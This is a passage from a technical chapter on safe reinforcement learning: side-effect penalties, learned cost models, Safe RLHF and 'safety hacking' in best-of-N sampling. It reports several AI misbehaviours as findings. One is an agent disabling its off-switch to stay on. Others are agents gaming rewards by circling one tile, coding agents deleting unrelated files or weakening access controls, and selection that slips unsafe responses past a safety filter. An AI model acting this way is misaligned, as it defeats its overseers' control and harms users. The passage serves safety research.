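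| The world if the agent had never acted | The robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts it back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The robot leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, eating the sushi makes the starting state unreachable, so a robot that must preserve that state tries to prevent the meal. Comparing the robot's results with what would have happened if it had never acted solves this problem, but creates another when the robot rescues a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it survives, and the robot can end the penalty by putting it back on the belt, where it will break.

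The stepwise baseline, which imagines the robot skipping only its latest action, removes that incentive because it penalises each change once. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows its weakness with an example in which a robot has to open a door to go shopping, and a vase will break if the door stays open. If the penalty includes predicted effects, it counts the broken vase as soon as the robot opens the door, even if the robot is about to close it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by preventing it.

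They respond by running the baseline from the start of the episode and rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible, counting only tasks that would also have been possible under the baseline. They say an auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with no task reward, some policy scores higher on it than the baseline policy does. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments. The method still allows the robot to put the vase back, unless the reward continues after the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues object that a continuing reward would give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, and they consider the problem unsolved.

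Doing nothing is also a strange standard for some tasks. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that a self-driving agent judged by that standard would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

The baseline also affects the budget. In the grid, breaking the vase on the first move of a 20-step episode adds a total penalty of 0.45 with the stepwise baseline. If the comparison is with never having acted, the robot receives a penalty of 0.45 on all 20 steps, or about 9.1 in total. In a world that changes by itself, the comparison with never having acted also depends on how much time has passed, so the designer has to add the time or the baseline state to the model's state before the penalty can be a cost c(s, a).

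### Useful changes and other people's options

Impact penalties can also discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty eventually shuts the plant down, and a lower penalty still doesn't distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste.

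AUP penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses, which seems to make this worse. Turner and colleagues defend the choice with a test in which the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch. Staying on increases what the agent can achieve, so a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch. The full version left the switch alone if the agent could plan several steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues accept this advantage but warn that penalising gains can obstruct desirable change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only losses.

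Designers could weight states or auxiliary goals differently, so that toxic waste counts for more than oxygen. This would help in the plant, but designers would have to know what is valuable, and a general penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* objects that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. A robot that locks a medicine cabinet and keeps the key can still open the cabinet, so its undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero, even though nobody else can get the medicine.

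### The state description

Both penalties also depend on how the designer describes the world. If the state in the grid leaves out the vase, only the robot's six positions remain, and breaking the vase has no relative reachability penalty. Extra detail can also cause problems. If the state records which of ten arrangements the broken pieces are in, and the robot can push them between arrangements, there are 60 broken-vase states and 5 intact ones. The relative reachability penalty for breaking the vase then falls from 5/11 to 5/65, or about 0.08. The chance that five random auxiliary goals all have their best state among the broken-vase states rises from 5% to 67%.

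Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is either constant or constantly changing, depending on how its state is described. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes many details. Lindner and colleagues warn that penalizing all of these changes may stop the agent from acting, while a weaker penalty may fail to prevent real damage. A coarser description of the environment only partly helps, because a small action can still change the weather.

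This limits how well general penalties can prevent the other harms in this section. They can protect a vase that the cost function omits if the vase appears in the state, but they do nothing about the fifth dose or the flat downstairs while the model leaves both out.

### Results from SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger test for side effects. The agent moves around a grid that follows Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. It earns reward for building patterns in marked cells or removing red patterns, but none for the fragile green patterns nearby.

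Damage to the green patterns is a hidden evaluation measure, so it must not guide training. To measure it, Wainwright and Eckersley let the world run for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes, then compare the average positions of green cells with those in a run where the agent never acted. The extra steps also capture damage that spreads after the episode ends.

The agents were trained with PPO and tested ten times on each of 100 levels per task. Some agents received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the results below, 1 is the maximum possible score or disruption.

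| Task | Penalty weight | Task performance | Green disruption | Yellow disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| Build patterns in a static world | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| Build patterns in a static world | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | none present |
| Remove patterns in a changing world | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove patterns in a changing world | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

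In the static world, the penalty reduced side effects but also made the agent worse at its task. In the changing world, some cells keep producing yellow ones at random. The penalised agent destroyed these to restore the starting state, which is the interference seen in the sushi example. The unpenalised agent's score of 0.09 is about what random variation alone produces.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. A neural network compressed views of the grid into a single number, and this number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned how well it could pursue that reward and then trained on its task with the AUP penalty.

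| Task | Side effects, as a share of plain PPO's | Reward compared with plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns in a changing world | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns, easy version | About 75% | About the same |

AUP did best in the changing world, where an agent with a simple penalty for differing from the starting state usually earned no reward. But on the removal task and the building task with more green cells, the agent with the simple penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent, though it also earned less reward.

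These results vary between runs and depend on the settings. In separate runs on the easy building task with the same default settings, the agent caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, compared with 28% as many in the main experiment. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and larger weights stopped it from moving. More than two auxiliary rewards gave poor results, which Turner and colleagues could not explain. They also tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, whereas *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) reports side effects on new levels.

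### Side effects in language-model agents

Research on side effects has since spread to language-model agents that use software tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly measured side effects in finished agents rather than trying to prevent them in training. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls one type "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. The user may see that the task is done without noticing the harm.

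Unauthorised side effects are still common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found such effects in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. Ambiguous requests were the riskiest, but tasks with clear instructions and hidden complications still averaged 8.4%.

The benchmark defines what the user has authorised and counts changes beyond it. In a CMDP, this would mean a cost for every unauthorised change, much like the provisional cost for an unchecked route. This approach suits office software because the program can compare records before and after a task. A physical robot has no complete record of the room, and even office records may not include what a customer does after receiving the wrong email.

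*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) looks at harm to third parties. Its agents can do favours for one another, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

Feedback about the consequences may be a better approach. Agents that received automatic reports of the errors their earlier changes had caused seemed able to keep granting favours while carrying them out more safely. These reports can include only the damage that the automatic tests detect.

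## Learning the cost function from demonstrations and human feedback

Designers who cannot list every harm may still know people who avoid those harms. For example, a porter may take a longer route around a laboratory every day because a trolley's vibrations would ruin the experiments there. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the training cost from expert demonstrations or from people's judgements of an agent's behaviour. This produces a cost model, a learned predictor of harm that replaces the handwritten c.

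### Inferring constraints from forgone reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning needs a known reward function and recordings of an expert. When the expert forgoes reward, the method assumes a constraint was the reason. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a lion on the shorter of two bridges. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the short bridge. The expert takes the long one, from which the algorithm can infer that the short bridge is off limits, but not the reason.

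Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the known reward, using the current cost model as the training cost and a budget close to zero.
2. Compare the policy's trajectories with the expert's.
3. Lower the cost of what the expert does, and raise the cost of what only the policy does.

An extra term in the cost model's training favours the fewest prohibitions that explain the expert's behaviour. The final cost model can then be used to train new agents.

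The comparison relies on a model of how the expert chooses. In a deterministic environment, the expert takes an allowed trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Σ exp(β r(τ′))

Here r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, the sum covers all allowed trajectories, and a larger β means the expert more reliably picks high-reward trajectories. Forbidding a high-reward trajectory that the expert never took makes the sum smaller, so the expert's actual choices become more probable.

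In the delivery robot example, route A earns 6, route B through the hall earns 10, and route C through the laboratory earns 9. A fourth route, D, runs along the open edge of a loading dock and earns only 2. The porter always takes A. With β = 1, the probability of that choice depends on which routes are forbidden.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| B | 4.7% |
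| B and C | 98.2% |
| B, C and D | 100% |

The demonstrations strongly suggest that B and C are both off limits. A robot retrained with those two prohibitions takes A and ruins no experiments, even though no sensor has ever recorded the damage. A handwritten cost based on the bumper could not have produced this behavior.

### Learned constraints on a lap track

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether learned constraints can stop specification gaming. In their LapGridWorld, an agent should drive clockwise around a rectangular track, and it earns a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. An agent trained on this reward steps on and off one such tile, earning 3 every second step, which is more than the expert earns by driving laps.

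The algorithm learned constraints from a single expert recording of 200 steps, and agents trained with those constraints matched the expert's performance. The state in this world is only the agent's current tile, so the cost model can't count laps, but a cost on anticlockwise moves is enough to rule out stepping back and forth.

This solution depends on someone having driven the track as intended, so the demonstration already contained the information missing from the reward. The experiment also doesn't show that inferring constraints works better than imitation, because a variant of a standard imitation method, which also had access to the reward, did equally well on the track.

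The two methods gave different results when Anwar and colleagues reused the learned constraints. They first trained a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of one region, then gave the learned constraints to a different robot and to a copy of the first with two legs disabled. Only agents using the inverse method's constraints reached expert level. Agents using the imitation method's constraints had no violations but got less reward than agents that ignored the constraints, apparently because the learned constraints forbade too much. Zero violations were therefore not evidence that a learned constraint was correct.

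### Several constraints that fit the same demonstrations

In the routes example, also forbidding D raises the probability of the porter's choice only from 98.2% to 100%. A porter who always took the most rewarding safe route would never use D, so the recordings would be the same whether or not the dock was dangerous. If the algorithm chose the smallest set of prohibitions, it did not forbid D, and the robot will drive along the edge when a later delivery earns 12 by that route.

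The opposite choice is to forbid everything the expert did not do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that earlier methods often ended up doing this, which makes the constraints useless for new tasks. Their method instead combines demonstrations of many tasks that share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, and each task takes the expert to different places.

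They also work out when demonstrations identify a constraint exactly, apart from its scale. In general, this requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy must use the constraint to its limit, and none can be a mixture of the others. A grid of 25 cells with eight moves would need 200 such policies. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery unrealistic and aim for a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is, in the limit, at least as safe. That guarantee assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates the algorithm searches. The algorithm uses the expert's own cost as the budget, so the budget will be loose if the expert is careless.

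Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the sets of cells that could be unsafe on a 5-by-5 grid containing a U-shaped hazard. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations of shortest safe paths reduce the number to 256, because only eight cells remain unvisited. Assuming that every shorter path the expert didn't take is unsafe reduces it to three. More demonstrations can't reduce it further, because every shorter path that crosses one of the two remaining uncertain cells also crosses the other.

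Inferring constraints from demonstrations fails if the stated reward is wrong. If a porter takes route A because it passes the coffee machine, and the stated reward omits this preference, the algorithm will wrongly forbid routes B and C. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations, which is why these methods usually assume that the reward is observable. A designer who uses them because the cost function is in doubt therefore has to rely on the reward being correct. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that active constraints also make an expert's reward harder to identify.

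Even ideal demonstrations may teach something other than the hazard itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the learned constraint covers all states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure. For example, a lorry driver who needs 40 metres to stop is never 30 metres from a wall at full speed, so the algorithm marks that state as unsafe, although a car that stops in 20 metres could still brake in time. In general, constraints learned from a less agile vehicle make a more agile one too cautious.

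This can be an advantage if the vehicle stays the same. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the method to train safety filters, which have to act before failure becomes unavoidable.

### Safety labels

Recognising dangerous behaviour is often easier than demonstrating the safe alternative. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator sees a trajectory in segments and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The algorithm must then infer which steps were unsafe.

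The method gives every step the label of its segment. A state and action get a cost of 1 if they appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise. If a robot passes through a harmless doorway in ten segments and hits someone later in seven of them, the doorway gets a cost of 1. An unsafe step never appears in a segment that the evaluator has correctly marked as safe. So if all the labels are correct and the data cover every state and action, the learned cost is never too low, and any policy that is feasible under it is also feasible under the evaluator's own standard.

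The majority rule also gives some protection against mistakes. Suppose the evaluator labels single steps and overlooks 40% of collisions at random. With enough data, 60% of the labels for a collision are still "unsafe", so its cost is 1. By contrast, a cost based directly on a bumper that misses 40% of contacts would be 40% too low. But more labels don't help if the evaluator doesn't know that vibration ruins experiments.

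Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows the budget, and they replaced human evaluators with a script that had access to the true cost. In 7 of 11 simulated environments, their method achieved roughly 80% or more of the performance of a Lagrangian method's best run with access to the true cost. Tasks with small obstacles required a label for every step because the robot touches an obstacle only briefly. To reduce labeling effort, the algorithm requests feedback only on trajectories with enough unfamiliar states. This took about 1,950 queries in one comparison.

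Low and Kumar also label whole trajectories, but their cost model can use the history of an episode. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a summary of earlier steps, estimates at each step the probability that the behaviour is still safe. The product of these estimates is the probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so one very low estimate is enough for the trajectory to be rated unsafe. The policy receives the same summary, which lets it act more carefully after risky steps.

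In one task, a walking robot had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit that was not given to the policy or the cost model. The designer still has to choose the required share of safe trajectories, which Low and Kumar set at 90%. Their method learned policies that met this target on the main tasks when safety was measured by the true rule rather than the cost model.

The cost model classified trajectories with 97% to 99% accuracy, but it learned from about 400,000 trajectories per task, all labelled by a script. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 1,100 hours to label them. The trajectories also came from an agent trained without constraints, so the accuracy figure doesn't directly describe how the constrained policy behaves.

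### Comparisons between trajectories

People may find it easier to say which of two trajectories is safer than to give either a number. The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If Ĉ is the learned total cost, the model predicts that a person will call τ₁ safer than τ₂ with probability

σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The same formula handles a safety label if it treats the label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is 0. The model therefore learns the budget as well as the cost from these labels.

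Li and colleagues point out that a model can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose four trajectories have true costs of 0, 0, 0 and 100, and the limit is 20. Relative to the limit, the costs are −20, −20, −20 and 80, with an average of 5, so the policy violates the constraint. A cost model that gives the last trajectory 20 instead of 80 produces the same ranking and safety labels, but its average is −10, so the policy appears feasible.

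True costs in safe reinforcement learning often have extreme values, because one collision tends to lead to others. Li and colleagues therefore change the training loss to push the learned costs of unsafe trajectories above the cost limit by a margin. They compared four methods on a navigation task with a cost limit of 20.

| Source of the cost | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Given by the simulator | 23.50 | 20.70 |
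| Standard Bradley–Terry model | 24.26 | 26.97 |
| Bradley–Terry model with a margin | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | 5.78 | 8.20 |

The standard model's policy exceeded the limit by about a third. Chirra and colleagues' method was too cautious, as their theory predicts, and lost most of the return. They had reported much better results on a similar task, but with a label for every step and a limit of 40.

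The margin helps, but it adds another parameter to set. A margin of 1 worked best, 0.1 made little difference and 2 made the policy too cautious. During policy training, the algorithm adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share in a small batch of new labels. A version that learned only from the original data, without these labels, had a true cost of 22.70, above the limit. Li and colleagues assume that the feedback contains no mistakes or inconsistencies, which is unlikely with real raters.

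### Safe RLHF

The same approach can train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally uses one reward model, trained on people's preferences between responses, so each rater has to weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters rank responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

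The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model C, which should be positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. A Lagrangian method then adjusts the language model to maximise the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below −d, a limit the designer chooses.

Dai and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human and AI judges also rated the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison, none of seven fixed penalty weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable multiplier.

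Asking raters about helpfulness and safety separately made their labels more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons. The cost model classified responses as safe or harmful with 95.62% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two.

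The constraint is also weaker than the one Dai and colleagues first wrote, which required C to be at most 0 for every response. They constrained the average instead because the stricter version is hard to train. Unlike the costs in most safe-learning benchmarks, C can be negative, so safe responses can offset a harmful one. If d is 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so the model satisfies the constraint.

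*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three later methods that change how the constraint works. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates a response.

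*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that also process images. Li and colleagues tested their margin on a small language model using the Safe RLHF data. An AI judge preferred the model's responses for harmlessness in 82.1% of comparisons, against 76.5% for the original method.

RAD addresses the problem of averages, and HC-RLHF addresses uncertainty from limited samples, but neither would reveal a harm that the raters missed. If a response causes harm outside the 14 categories, raters who follow the instructions will mark it as safe.

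### Errors that move into the data

When the cost is learned, all six choices that separate true harm from the training algorithm remain. Some of them are now made by experts and raters, who may know more than the designer but have their own limits.

| Choice | What learning can correct | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | An expert avoids a harm that the designer forgot | The expert was never tempted, or the raters don't know about it |
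| Which variable stands for it | The model combines many variables, including past ones | None of its inputs reflects the harm |
| Which sensor reads it | Random labelling mistakes cancel out | Raters watch a video in which the harm is out of view |
| How readings become c | Comparisons put harms in order | The order does not show how much worse one harm is |
| How c adds up | Labels can apply to whole trajectories | Training may still limit only an average |
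| What the budget is | Safety labels show where people draw the line | The line depends on who gave the labels |

Learning the cost function therefore works best for harms that people recognise when they see them but can't easily write as a formula, such as aggressive lane changes. It also helps when the designer has forgotten something that any competent expert would avoid, provided the demonstrations include cases where experts gave up reward to avoid it.

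Learning the cost function from people helps much less with harms that everyone overlooks. An engineer can read the terms of a handwritten cost function and notice that some are missing. With a learned one, the engineer has to examine the demonstrations and labels instead, and work out which places the expert never had a reason to enter and what the raters could not see. High accuracy on held-out labels does not reveal these gaps, because those labels come from the same people watching the same recordings.

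## How optimisation amplifies errors in a learned safety model

Even a cost model that is almost always right can lead to mostly harmful outputs if a system searches through many candidates and tends to pick the ones the model gets wrong. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse this problem for a common way of answering a prompt with a language model:

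1. Sample N responses independently.
2. Keep the responses whose score from a learned safety model reaches a threshold b.
3. Return the remaining response that a learned reward model scores highest. If none remains, return nothing.

Safety hacking means returning a response that passes the learned safety test but violates the true safety criterion. The selection of responses can cause this by itself, even if nobody attacks the system.

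The risk has two parts, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of unsafe responses among those the safety model accepts. If the reward model tends to rank unsafe responses above safe ones, optimisation raises the risk above that share, and this increase is amplification.

### Contamination and ranking

Suppose that 39% of a model's responses are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe but accepted, and the safety model rejects the other 60%. Contamination, the unsafe share of accepted responses, is then 1/40, or 2.5%. A system that picks an accepted response at random returns an unsafe one 2.5% of the time, however many responses it samples.

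*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that only mark answers right or wrong. If such a model rejects some good answers, sampling more can make up for this, but any bad answers it accepts permanently limit the share of selected answers that are good.

Ranking can greatly increase the chance of an unsafe response. If 1% of samples are unsafe but accepted by the safety model, and these score higher than every safe response, the system returns an unsafe response whenever any of its N samples is one of these. The probability of this is at least 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 0.01 for N = 1, 0.63 for N = 100 and 0.99 for N = 500.

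### The reward-tail condition

Unsafe responses don't have to outscore every safe one. Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single sample is safe, accepted and has a learned reward above t, and let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for unsafe samples. If no safe accepted sample scores above t and at least one unsafe accepted sample does, the system returns an unsafe response. For any t, therefore,

P(unsafe) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))ᴺ − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))ᴺ

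The first term is the probability that no safe accepted sample scores above t. The second subtracts the probability that no accepted sample, safe or unsafe, scores above t. With N = 100, Ψ_A = 0.001 and Ψ_B = 0.02, the lower bound is 0.905 − 0.120, or about 0.79. If the values are swapped, with 0.02 for safe responses and 0.001 for unsafe ones, a matching upper bound limits the probability of returning an unsafe response to at most about 0.21.

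As N grows, a sample needs a higher score to be selected. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if the threshold t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe accepted samples above it, N × Ψ_A(t), shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N × Ψ_B(t), grows without limit. This is the tail condition, named after the upper tail of a distribution, where the highest scores lie. It can hold even if unsafe responses are rare and score lower on average, provided that the reward model occasionally overrates them greatly.

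The toy experiment uses the percentages from the earlier example. Safe accepted responses have a true reward of 0.8, and unsafe accepted ones have a true reward of 0.2. The learned reward is the true reward plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe responses and 1.0 for the unsafe ones. Increasing the number of samples from one to 8,192 raised the rate of safety hacking among returned responses from 0.023 to 0.9996 and lowered the average true reward from about 0.79 to 0.20.

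By a rough calculation, 8,192 samples include about 3,200 safe and 82 unsafe accepted responses. The highest learned reward is typically about 1.5 among the safe responses but about 2.6 among the unsafe ones, because their noise is five times as large. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the smaller noise, an unsafe response rarely had the highest reward, and safety hacking fell to zero by N = 32. Sampling more was therefore harmful only because the reward model's errors were larger for unsafe responses.

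### Average accuracy

Suppose one response in 1,000 is unsafe but accepted by the safety model, which is right about all the others. Its accuracy is 99.9%, and a test on 500 random responses would reveal no mistakes about 61% of the time. But if the reward model scores these unsafe responses even slightly above the safe ones, a system that samples 3,000 responses and returns the highest-scoring accepted one has a 95% chance of returning an unsafe response.

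Wachi and colleagues prove a general version. However small the share ε of unsafe accepted responses, there are cases where both learned models have typical errors proportional to √ε, but drawing a few times 1/ε samples makes safety hacking very likely. Better average accuracy delays safety hacking in these cases but doesn't prevent it. The earlier bound on true harm avoided this by using the largest error in any state and action. Here the largest error is never small, because the safety model gives an unsafe response a score of at least b when the correct score is 0.

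### Results with language models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues used 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, to generate 256 responses to each prompt, and filtered the responses with Llama Guard, a learned safety model. A separate classifier from HarmBench, one of the three collections, provided the hidden evaluation measure by labelling responses as safe or unsafe.

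Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, first ranked the accepted responses. Another reward model, Skywork, then replaced Beaver, and in a separate test ShieldGemma replaced Llama Guard. The system can return an unsafe response either because it has accepted no safe one or because an unsafe response outranks the best safe one. The table gives each case as a percentage of the prompts for which the system returned a response.

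| Safety model and reward model | N | No safe response accepted | Unsafe response ranked first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 1 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 256 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 256 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 1 | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 256 | 1.0 | 13.8 | 14.8 |

Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding. With one sample, the reward model has nothing to rank, so it makes no difference.

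More sampling makes the system more likely to find at least one safe response. With Beaver, the added risk from ranking outweighs this benefit, and safety hacking rises from 9.1% to 13.4%. With Skywork, it falls to 6.8%. The candidates, the safety model's decisions and the HarmBench labels were identical in both cases, so only the ranking can explain the difference. Knowing how often a safety model makes mistakes is therefore not enough to predict whether more sampling will make the system safer, because that also depends on how the reward model scores those mistakes.

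Beaver's training may explain part of the result. Safe RLHF uses a separate cost model for harmlessness, so little in Beaver's training would have taught it to give a harmful but detailed answer a low score. Beaver may therefore offer little protection when the safety model fails. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

As N grew, Beaver's scores for the selected responses rose, but an AI judge that considered both safety and usefulness rated them lower. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this pattern for reward models with a sketch in which the learned reward keeps rising while true preference levels off or falls. A chapter on constraints could use the same sketch, with safety as the falling curve.

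The increase with Beaver is much smaller than in the toy experiment, and the fall with Skywork covers only 256 samples, so it doesn't rule out a later rise. All the prompts were requests for harmful content, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so Wachi and colleagues do not treat its labels as ground truth. When it disagrees with Llama Guard about a response, the experiment counts the response as safety hacking even if Llama Guard is right.

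### Coverage control

One remedy is to stop the ranking from concentrating on a few high-scoring responses. Let p(y) be the probability of response y in a random draw from the accepted responses, called the reference distribution, and let π(y) be the probability that the system returns it. The coverage coefficient is

C = Σ π(y)² / p(y)

It equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as the system favours a few responses. If κ is the contamination, then

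| P(unsafe) − κ | ≤ √( (C − 1) κ (1 − κ) )

With a contamination of 2.5%, the bound gives these limits.

| Coverage coefficient C | Highest possible probability of an unsafe response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 1.1 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 40 | 100% |

The bound does not depend on the number of samples, so a system that keeps C small can sample any number of responses. Average accuracy also becomes useful again, because it limits κ. If the safety model's root-mean-square error is 0.1, the threshold is 0.95 and the model accepts 40% of responses, contamination can't exceed 0.1² / (0.95² × 0.4), or about 2.8%.

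Wachi and colleagues implement this with constrained pessimistic sampling. The method clips extreme rewards to a fixed range, then gives each accepted response a weight of max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is its clipped reward, β sets the degree of caution and λ is chosen so that the weights average 1. It then draws each response with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose three accepted responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, λ is 1 and the weights are 0, 1 and 2, so the system returns the top response two thirds of the time and the second best one third. With β = 4, the probabilities are 25%, 33% and 42%. With β = 0.2, the system always returns the top response, as in best-of-N.

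In the toy experiment with β = 1, safety hacking stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N, far below the bound of 34%. With β = 0.02, it reached 15% at N = 8,192. Staying near the reference distribution is more cautious, but it gives up some of the benefit of a good reward model.

No value of β removes contamination. Even if C is 1, the system returns unsafe responses at the rate κ, because it has no information that separates them from the safe ones. Lowering κ requires a better safety model. The bound limits improvement as well as deterioration. Skywork tended to rank safe responses higher, and at N = 256 the cautious method had a safety-hacking rate of 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for taking the top response. Coverage control is therefore most useful when the designer doesn't know how the reward model ranks the safety model's mistakes.

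### Robots and policy training

These theorems apply to independent samples that the system filters once and then ranks. They don't cover a search that uses earlier scores to decide what to generate next, or training that changes the policy. Wachi and colleagues suspect that repeated steering towards high scores could amplify errors more, but have not shown this.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about repeated decisions by robots that choose among sampled actions. The researchers tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A simulator predicted each sequence's result and scored it for safety and progress, and the researchers deliberately put errors into some of the predictions.

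One analysis kept only the candidate actions that the simulator predicted to be safe, then chose the one with the most predicted progress. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this rise may be due to which decisions were counted. The count excluded decisions where no candidate looked safe. There were 268 of these with 5 candidates and none with 75, so the second count probably includes more dangerous situations.

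Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidate actions from one to 75 reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the benefit. Some tasks became much more dangerous, but Khattar and colleagues picked those examples after seeing the results. Choosing at random among high-scoring actions, which resembles coverage control, helped modestly. For example, it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% with a simulator that understated how strongly the arm responds.

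Some safe reinforcement learning methods filter sampled actions with learned models. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train a policy and a hazard critic on recorded data. The critic predicts the worst future violation, and the policy samples from a narrower range of actions when the critic predicts danger. The method met the cost limits on every task they evaluated, but they build the critic's target from the recorded cost, so any harm with a recorded cost of zero counts as safe.

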